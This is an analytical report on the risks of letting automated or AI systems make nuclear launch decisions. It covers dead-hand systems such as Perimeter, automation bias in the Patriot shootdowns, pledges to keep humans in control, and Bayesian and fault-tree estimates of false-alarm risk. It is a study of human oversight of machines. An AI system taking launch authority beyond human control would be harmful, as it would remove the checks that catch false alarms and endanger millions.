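# Calculating the Risk of Delegating Nuclear Launch Decisions to Automated Systems

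## What delegating a launch decision means

Delegating a nuclear launch decision means giving a machine, in advance, authority over part or all of the decision to launch. Nine states have, or almost certainly have, nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Wherever outsiders know the arrangements, a national leader gives the order and a chain of people passes it to the crews who fire. These people are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. Computers have been part of NC3 for decades, but they have mostly carried information up and orders down, whereas delegation would give them a part in deciding whether to launch.

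A state might want to delegate launch decisions to a machine because a nuclear attack could kill its leaders or destroy its missiles before anyone responds. A machine could respond sooner, or after the leaders are dead, but it could also respond to a false alarm.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. Governments do not publish timetables for what happens between launch and impact, so the times below are round figures common in public writing about American forces. Accounts differ by several minutes.

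Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Crews at warning centres then spend two or three minutes judging whether the signal is a missile and where it is heading. Ground radars give a second, physically different kind of evidence, but a missile coming over the Arctic doesn't rise above their horizon until about ten minutes into its flight. Meanwhile, officers call the leader, describe the warning and set out the options. Estimates of the time left for the leader to decide range from about five minutes to a little over ten. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast with two former American arms control officials, the host Jordan Schneider speaks of five minutes. Sending and authenticating the order takes a minute or two, and crews of land-based missiles can fire a couple of minutes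 after that. Submarine crews need longer, but they have less reason to hurry because they are hard to find.

Launch on warning means launching before the incoming missiles land, on evidence from one kind of sensor. Launch under attack also means launching before they land, but only after two kinds of sensor have detected the attack. Many writers call both "launch on warning." Waiting for the second sensor leaves less time to decide. A leader who waits for radar starts deliberating around minute ten or twelve, and the wait could last the whole flight of a submarine-launched missile.

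The time pressure on a launch decision comes from a state's choices about its nuclear forces. The retired US general Jack Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), notes that the timeline may shrink to "mere minutes" under launch on warning, while in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), writes that a state without missiles in fixed silos would not have to launch early to save them. Anyone assessing an automated system meant to give leaders more time should therefore consider other ways to gain that time.

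The last part of the sequence is already heavily automated, but the machines involved carry out a decision that a person has made. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes an American network, in service since 1968, that could keep transmitting launch messages after the command centres were destroyed, provided a person had started it. It also cites reports that American and Russian missiles can switch to wartime targets in ten seconds.

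### Degrees of delegation

Between a radar screen and a doomsday machine lie several arrangements, which differ in what is left for a person to judge.

1. Machine help with sensor data. Software sorts the signals and people interpret them. American early warning works this way now, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. One example is software that Northrop Grumman, the arms manufacturer, was developing in 2024 to discard false missile tracks by looking at an object's speed, shape and altitude.
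2. Machine assessment of whether an attack is real. Here the operator receives a conclusion in place of a measurement. During a Soviet false alarm in 1983, the duty officer's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only a flash of light.
3. Advance authority given to officers. The leader authorises certain commanders to launch under stated conditions if they cannot reach anyone above them. President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s. No machine takes part, so this is the human counterpart of delegation, and a useful comparison: it deals with the same danger, a dead or unreachable leader, and keeps a person's judgement on the spot.
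4. A dead hand armed by humans. A dead hand is a system meant to secure retaliation when the leadership has died or lost contact. Leaders switch it on in a crisis. From then on it monitors for conditions that they fixed beforehand, and if those occur it either launches or hands the authority to someone who can.
5. Fully automatic launch. Nobody stands between the sensors and the missiles. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) turns on a machine of this kind. There is no public evidence of a real one.

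A system's formal position on this list can be misleading. Lin imagines a command chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, with no people in between. The leader makes the final decision, so the state can truthfully say that it keeps a human "in the loop", but the leader's only information comes from the machine. People also tend to defer to machines they have found reliable, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz and colleagues cite the American Patriot air defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The operators had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. The practical test for an analyst is whether the person in the loop has both the time and some independent basis for refusing. Without both, machine assessment may differ little from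 automatic launch, even if a person formally approves it.

### Perimeter

The real system closest to a dead hand is the Soviet Perimeter. Its existence is fairly well established. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. How it works is less certain, because the public description rests largely on interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the early 1990s, and on later journalism.

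In the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues piece together, leaders would activate the system in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the network detected one, the system would check whether communications with the General Staff still worked. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between 15 minutes and an hour depending on the account, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would fire communication rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

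On this account, Perimeter is semi-automatic. Humans arm it and fire the rockets, while the machine transfers authority past the normal chain of command to a few people in a bunker. But the witnesses disagree. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed a dead hand but never put one into service. Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin described a working system, without making clear how much of it was automatic. Horowitz and colleagues think the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version, which would reconcile the accounts, but the evidence does not settle the question.

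Former officers said Perimeter was meant to calm the Soviet leadership. With retaliation assured, a leader facing an ambiguous warning could wait. The obvious use of such a system is to deter the Americans, yet Moscow kept it secret from them. The trigger suits the reported purpose because it depends on explosions, so a false missile track on a satellite feed would not by itself satisfy it.

### Two errors and how to count them

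Any arrangement for launching nuclear weapons can lead to a mistaken launch, which responds to an attack that is not happening, or a failed retaliation, in which the state does not launch after a real attack although it had meant to. Military writers call this tension the always-never dilemma, because the forces must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, thinks meeting both demands is effectively impossible.

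States differ in which error they fear more. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman that found American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors will miss a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state that doubts its ability to strike back to accept more automation.

Comparing the errors requires annual probability and expected cost. The annual probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once in a given year. Expected cost is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its damage.

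A warehouse owner who installs automatic sprinklers has in effect authorised a device to soak the stock without asking anyone. Suppose the sprinklers go off without a fire once in fifty years on average, and ruin $50,000 of goods when they do. The annual probability of that error is about 2 per cent, and its expected cost is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000 a year. Suppose also that a fire breaks out in one year out of a hundred, that the sprinklers fail in one fire out of ten, and that a fire they fail to control costs $2 million. The annual probability of this second error is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a twentieth of the first, but its expected cost is twice as high, at 0.001 × $2 million, or $2,000 a year. Together the two errors cost an expected $3,000 a year. This is a long-run average, and the owner will lose nothing in most years and far more than $3,000 in a bad one.

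If the annual chance of a false discharge stays at 2 per cent and the years are independent, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

The warehouse owner can take these figures from the records of thousands of other buildings, but no such records exist for nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues note that there is no actual data on what reliably signals an imminent surprise nuclear attack. An analyst therefore has to calculate the probabilities from other estimates, such as the rate of false alarms and the chance that each safeguard catches one.

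### Has anyone proposed it?

Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust a computer with the launch decision, and calls the idea of handing the launch codes to ChatGPT a misleading caricature. But in August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, had published an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might not have enough time to decide. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence (AI) that would detect an attack, choose among responses fixed in advance and direct the forces accordingly.

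The 2019 proposal is delegation by any reasonable definition, even if a president fixes the responses beforehand, because a machine would determine whether an attack was happening, which is the hardest question in the sequence. Counting the president's advance choice as the whole decision would bring the two positions closer, but it would leave out the machine's part. Lin's position is stronger if he means that no government has adopted the idea. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

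### Official commitments and actual use in late 2026

The American commitment dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former official who suggested such a pledge in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk that Pentagon staff found the idea weird and let it through almost because they had larger concerns. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI. In a 2022 working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI.

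On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That covers far more decisions than the 2024 sentence, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Lin lists no comparable Russian pledge.

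On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that start launch decisions on their own. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every other nuclear weapons state also voted against it or abstained.

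Three governments opposed a resolution that cites their own promises, but their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, because the resolution covers all of NC3 and calls for public doctrines. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with a wider hostility to international rules on AI. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

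AI's current role in NC3 is mostly secret. In War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Isabelle Williams is more worried. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), she writes that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

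These accounts are compatible, because much of what informs a nuclear decision comes from systems outside NC3. Agahi describes a Pentagon project that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats and find connections that analysts might miss. This project is near the line between helping with sensor data and assessing an attack. The American and French commitments extend to such a system because they cover "informing" a decision, while the 2024 statement with China covers only the decision itself.

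## Framing the choice: two kinds of error and the break-even probability

In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) notes that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, he adds, but for a given budget, guarding more strictly against one usually means guarding less strictly against the other. An analyst therefore has to decide how much more of one error to accept in exchange for less of the other, and can work out the structure of that decision before collecting any data.

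Delegation sets a rule for every warning over many years, but the arithmetic is easiest to see with a single warning.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a leader has received a warning and must either launch now or wait. A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem. It forks first at the choice, and each branch then forks again at the thing the leader doesn't control, which here is whether the attack is real. Call the probability that it is real p. The damage depends on three quantities:

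- A, the damage that a real attack does
- D, the damage from a mistaken launch, including the other side's reply
- F, the added loss if the state suffers an attack and fails to retaliate

D is hard to price, and some people doubt that F is a loss at all, since retaliation cannot undo an attack. For any positive values of D and F, the tree has these four endings:

| Choice | Attack is real (probability p) | Alarm is false (probability 1 − p) | Expected cost |
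|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | A | D | pA + (1 − p)D |
| Wait | A + F | 0 | p(A + F) |

The damage A occurs whether the leader launches or waits, so it cancels. (An analyst who thinks an early launch would limit the damage can count that benefit as part of F.) Launching has the lower expected cost only if pF is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

p > D/(D + F)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50 per cent if the two losses are equal, 5/6 (83 per cent) if D, the loss from a mistaken launch, is five times F, and 99 per cent if D is a hundred times F. In odds, the rule is p/(1 − p) > D/F, so if D is five times F, the odds that the attack is real must be better than five to one.

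The rule dates from early deterrence theory. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. In the book version, he compares the odds of being attacked with the ratio of the loss from erroneously attacking to the loss from erroneously failing to attack. He scores peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0, and being surprised at −0.5. Each error then loses 0.5, so the break-even probability is one half. Neither side attacks until the probability passes that point, and both attack just above it.

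Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called the same quantity the "critical risk." Both men were writing about striking first out of fear rather than responding to a warning, but the same algebra applies. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg used the critical risk to compare weapons and deployments. He argued that submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles raise it, because a state that can ride out an attack loses less by waiting.

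In the table above, a state that waits always loses the chance to retaliate. If it could still retaliate nine times out of ten after waiting, the expected loss from waiting would shrink to a tenth of F, and the threshold would rise from 83 to 98 per cent.

### How often a warning is real

The leader must compare that threshold with p, and p is not the accuracy of the sensors. A sensor that detects every attack can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It combines the base rate, meaning how often attacks occur at all, with how often the warning appears when there is an attack and when there isn't. If every real attack sets off a warning, the probability that a given warning is real is

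attacks per year / (attacks per year + false alarms per year)

This example assumes, for illustration, an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. It also uses a rate of two serious false alarms a year, the higher of the two annual counts that *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives for the United States between 1977 and 1983. At these rates, the warning centre would see, on average, one real attack and 20,000 false alarms in 10,000 years. About one warning in 20,000 would be real, far below the break-even probability of five in six.

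To pass the 83 per cent threshold at that attack rate, false alarms would have to come less than once in 50,000 years. One false alarm in that time, against five real attacks, would only just meet it.

The case for launching still fails if the attack rate is much higher. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk of nuclear deterrence failing on the order of 1 per cent a year. That figure covers major nuclear war from any cause, so it overstates the rate of surprise attack. Even at that rate, with two false alarms a year, only about one warning in 200 would be real.

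Further evidence can raise p, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence must be. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm. Moving from 1 to 20,000 against to 5 to 1 in favour takes a ratio of 100,000. If ground radar confirms every real attack and one false alarm in a thousand, its confirmation would bring the odds to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 per cent. Confirmation from another sensor of the same quality would bring them to 50 to 1, well past the threshold, but only if its errors were independent of the radar's. If the same faults caused both sensors' false alarms, the second confirmation would leave the odds at 1 to 20.

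Measures of accuracy that omit the base rate can badly mislead. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) models four allied states that vote on whether to retaliate, and assesses voting rules much as doctors assess a diagnostic test. Aambø varies the number of votes required, plots the share of real attacks that lead to retaliation against the share of false alarms that do, and picks the point where the first share exceeds the second by the most. When two of the four votes are required, the states retaliate, on average, after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms.

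With two false alarms a year, that rule would cause a mistaken launch about every four years. Aambø presents the numbers as stylised illustrations, not as proposed policy. But subtracting one share from the other treats attacks and false alarms as equally common, and errors on either as equally harmful. An analyst who uses the method for launch decisions therefore has to add the base rate and the ratio of D to F.

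### Thin evidence and the option of waiting

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, consider how to interpret signals from the American warning system when there is little evidence from which to estimate a base rate. They define probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened and revise it as signals arrive. Because the resulting probabilities may be imprecise, they separately consider how uncertainty about them should affect a prudent decision when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack.

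To choose once between launching and waiting, an analyst who minimises expected loss needs only the average of the plausible probabilities, which can be far from the middle guess. Someone who gives equal weight to an attack rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100,000 might report 1 in 10,000 as a compromise, but the average is about 1 in 2,000 because almost all of it comes from the higher rate. A warning would then be real about once in 4,000 cases, which is five times as often as before but still far below the threshold.

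Uncertainty matters more when the leader can wait for better information. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an intelligence analyst who decides in each period whether to issue an alert or wait for the next signal. Waiting may prevent a false alert, but it leaves less time to respond. Their model also allows for signals that share a source, so two reports from one spy don't count as independent confirmation.

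Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their analysis to the days before Pearl Harbor. After 26 November 1941, the Americans intercepted no radio signals that they attributed to the Japanese carrier force. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat this silence as evidence, because a fleet approaching Hawaii was likely to keep silent, and conclude that it carried considerable information that people misread at the time.

Perimeter, a dead-hand system, reportedly checks for lost contact with the General Staff. Bayes' rule applies to this silence as it does to a radar track. Silence is evidence that the leaders are dead only to the extent that it is more likely after a strike than after an ordinary communications failure.

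### The same calculation in a crisis

A yearly average hides large swings in risk. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the total risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, but only 0.13 per cent of the time. On those figures, the risk that month was more than 75 times the average. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with a crisis-level attack rate.

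Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, compares estimates from two people who managed the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at no more than 1 in 100.

The expected number of false alarms depends partly on how long the crisis lasts. Barrett and colleagues give 13 days for the period of highest tension in 1962 and 30 days for the American military alert. At two false alarms a year, the expected number is 0.07 in 13 days and 0.16 in 30. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. If such alarms come at random, that corresponds to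 an average of 0.69 per crisis. The table gives the approximate chance that a warning is real under each combination.

| Chance of attack during the crisis | 0.07 false alarms expected | 0.16 expected | 0.69 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| 1 in 3 | 82% | 67% | 32% |
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 75% | 42% |

Only the combination of Kennedy's higher figure and the fewest false alarms passes 83 per cent. Even that overstates the case for launching, because Kennedy was talking about war, and a war over Cuba might not have begun with a missile attack on the United States. Still, a rule that is absurd in peacetime comes close to break-even in a bad enough crisis.

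The left-hand column may also be too optimistic, because warning centres can relax their standards in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD, the command that assesses missile warnings for North America, gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. High tension could count as one of them, so a false alarm from a single sensor could then be enough. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

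If the warning centre has already counted the tension as evidence, a leader who applies Bayes' rule by starting from a high base rate for a crisis and then updating on the centre's "high confidence" counts the same tension twice.

### From one warning to a standing policy

A government that considers delegation is choosing a policy before it knows which warnings will come. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four such policies for the American forces, from launching only after impact to launching on warning. For each policy, they proposed a method of computing the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, used a different model and found that accidental war was not very probable with a policy of launch under attack, but significantly more likely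 with launch on warning.

To weigh such results against each other, an analyst needs both errors on one scale. They don't start out that way: Schelling pointed out that false alarms accumulate with time, while a failure to respond can occur only when there is an attack. Multiplying the second error by the attack rate puts both on an annual footing. Let m be the expected number of mistaken launches a year, a the expected number of attacks a year, and r the reliability of retaliation, meaning the probability that the state retaliates as it intended after an attack. Mistaken launches then cost mD a year on average. Each attack costs A, plus F in the fraction 1 − r of cases where retaliation fails. Therefore

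annual cost = mD + a[A + (1 − r)F]

Write m₀, a₀ and r₀ for the present arrangement and m₁, a₁ and r₁ for delegation. Delegation lowers the annual cost only if

(m₁ − m₀)D < a₀[A + (1 − r₀)F] − a₁[A + (1 − r₁)F]

The left side is the cost of any extra mistaken launches. The right side is the saving from fewer attacks, more reliable retaliation, or both. If delegation has no effect on the attack rate, the condition shrinks to

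m₁ − m₀ < a(r₁ − r₀)F/D

Suppose delegation raises the reliability of retaliation from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and D is still five times F. The right side is then 0.0001 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.000003, so delegation is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than one mistaken launch in about 333,000 years. Even if delegation raised reliability from zero to 100 per cent, the limit would be one in 50,000 years, the same figure as for the single warning.

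An effect on the attack rate can change the answer. In the next table, F is one million units of loss, and A and D are five million each. The probabilities are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Arrangement | Mistaken launches a year (m) | Attacks a year (a) | Reliability (r) | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 570 |
| Delegation, same attack rate | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 605 |
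| Delegation, attacks 10% rarer | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.95 | 554.5 |
| More submarines, no delegation | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 555 |

Delegation makes matters worse in the second row and better in the third. The rows differ only because the third assumes a 10 per cent fall in the attack rate, a rate that nobody can measure. The attack itself accounts for 500 of the 570 units in the first row, so a small change in the attack rate outweighs a large improvement in retaliation. Scouras warns that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. The formula can't resolve that uncertainty, but it shows which estimate determines whether delegation helps or harms.

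It also omits what states may gain or lose without a nuclear war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines how a state might use automation for coercion, deliberately raising the risk of nuclear use to win a dispute. Such a state would see some advantage in a higher m. Accounting for that motive requires a separate term for the political gains and losses.

### Common framing errors

For leaders who face a mistaken alarm of the most serious kind, Barrett and colleagues use ranges of launch probabilities that average one third in calm times and one half in a crisis. The calm-time range is based on a single case, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and the crisis range on none, so both mainly reflect ignorance. Some critics of automation instead set m₀ at zero, which compares the machine with a perfect human.

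A human veto also does not guarantee an independent judgement. In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which destroyed a British plane, the operators had a full minute to override the system but did not, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

The opposite mistake is to leave people out. Marsh criticises a model by Bereanu in which a false alarm passes automatically through the American warning and launch systems and then the Soviet ones, ending in war, because in practice people check the information at several points. Bereanu's model describes the system Marsh studied poorly, though it is closer to what two fully automatic systems would produce. A fair comparison uses separate error rates for the present system, including the people in it.

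Another error is to compare delegation only with the status quo. In the last row of the table, extra submarines achieve the same reliability as the machine with no additional mistaken launches. Their result matches the most favourable case for delegation, even though the table assumes they have no effect on the attack rate. The analyst would have to add the purchase prices of the submarines and the automated system. Schelling recommended survivable forces as a remedy for hasty reactions to false alarms long before anyone proposed an AI dead hand. The comparison should also include giving military officers advance authority to launch, which carries its own risk of an unauthorised launch.

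Analysts may also count only their own country's losses. If D covers one country's dead and the other country would lose as many, counting both doubles D and raises the threshold from 83 to 91 per cent. Schelling showed how this omission can hurt both sides. In his model, each country sets its warning system to protect itself and ignores the danger that its false alarms create for the other. Both end up with more sensitive systems, and a higher risk of war, than they would have chosen together. If the two countries were equally likely to launch a deliberate attack and had to accept identical systems, their best agreement would be to have no warning systems.

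The other side's reaction also affects *a*. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to station vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to the damage the Soviet Union could expect if it struck first, but much to the damage it would suffer if it waited and the Americans struck. The Soviet critical risk would fall, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack would be enough to make striking first look preferable.

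## Estimating how often a false alarm could lead to war

The formula for a standing policy needs a value for m₀, the expected number of mistaken launches a year under the present arrangement. No mistaken launch has ever happened, so m₀ can't be calculated from past frequency. Estimates are also scarce. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) found only a handful of studies in seven decades that tried to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war. The fullest of these on false alarms between the United States and Russia is the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, which breaks a mistaken launch into steps and estimates each from the available evidence.

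### The warning record

During the Cold War, NORAD handled a warning through up to three conference calls, each with more senior people on the line. Duty officers at any of four command posts could start a missile display conference when a sensor showed something that might be a launch. If it still looked like a threat, senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference added the president. Marsh reported in 1985 that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, and gave NORAD's counts of the other two types.

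| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Display conferences on possible threats increased sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the growing number of alerts to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the equipment was not necessarily getting worse. But the trend makes a single annual rate hard to justify. If these conferences had occurred at random at their average rate of 143 a year, nearly every year would have had between 119 and 167, but only 1980 fell within that range.

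Counting the six threat assessment conferences may overstate how often two kinds of sensor both falsely indicate an attack. Barrett and colleagues describe such a conference as the response to confirmation from a second kind of sensor, but Marsh reports that the sensor site did not confirm a threat in any of the six cases. Marsh also reports that under NORAD's later procedures, the staff would probably have stopped before calling the conference.

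### Four serious alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training tape on a live warning computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused a false alarm. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that no attack was under way.

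On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for telling his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and had no authority to launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile exhaust.

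On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that Russian officials apparently feared a nuclear attack could begin with a single missile exploding high in the atmosphere and disabling their electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

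Barrett uses these cases to show the limits of requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. The rule can screen out a satellite false alarm caused by sunlight, but not a fault that arises outside the sensors, as in 1980, or a real rocket that looks like an attack on both satellite and radar.

Historians disagree about how close past incidents came to causing nuclear war. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have led to one. They cite Patricia Lewis and her co-authors, who think many incidents came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who thinks none has come close since 1945. The list is probably incomplete. An account of Cold War false alarms published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that many remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame.

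In their model, Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 alarm as equivalent to a threat assessment conference that went no further. They treat the 1995 alarm as a missile attack conference, the only one they know of in either country.

### The fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Gates connect the events. An event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, while an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Here the accident at the top is a launch by either country in response to a mistaken indication of attack.

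Below it, an OR gate joins a branch for calm periods and a branch for crises. The calm branch has an AND gate with four conditions:

- there is no crisis
- a false alarm reaches the level of a threat assessment conference
- officers promote it to a missile attack conference
- the leader decides to launch

The false alarm has its own OR gate, because it can come from an ordinary error or from a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like a strike by the other country.

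The crisis branch has the same steps and one more source of alarms. In calm times, a display conference that goes no further does no harm. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis, a display-level alarm can count as a serious indication of attack if nobody has explained it by the time the leader must decide. This adds another AND gate, which requires both that the alarm occurs and that explaining it takes longer than the decision time.

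To put numbers on the tree, Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is x a year, the probability of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−xt)

The probability of at least one alarm in a given year is 86 per cent at a rate of two alarms a year, and 1.98 per cent at a rate of 0.02 a year. For rare events the rate and the annual probability are almost equal, so the model's annual probability can stand in for m₀.

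An OR gate adds the rates below it. An AND gate multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability of each further condition, given the conditions before it. Suppose two alarms a year reach the threat assessment level, officers escalate one in 50 of them, and leaders launch on one in four of those. The rate of mistaken launches is then 2 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.01 a year.

### Probabilities for things that have never happened

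The hardest input to estimate is the probability that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm. One such alarm has occurred in calm times, in 1995, and it did not lead to a launch. The observed launch rate is therefore zero, but one case is far too little evidence to conclude that the probability is zero.

Barrett and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of the probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence comes in. If p is the chance of a launch on each alarm, the chance of no launch in n alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting the prior by that chance, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives

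f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), which gives the averages of one third for calm times (n = 1) and one half for crises (n = 0).

When n is this small, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and gives a posterior mean of 1/(2n + 2) after n cases without a launch. For the single case of 1995, the estimate is a quarter instead of a third. With a long record, it is about half the uniform-prior estimate.

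Barrett and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that officers promote a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. Here n is the number of threat assessment conferences they assume have occurred since 1975, roughly when the modelled warning systems and procedures came into use. The formula applies to a record with no promotions, which is hard to reconcile with their treatment of the 1995 incident as a missile attack conference. Counting one promotion would double the mean to 2/(n + 2).

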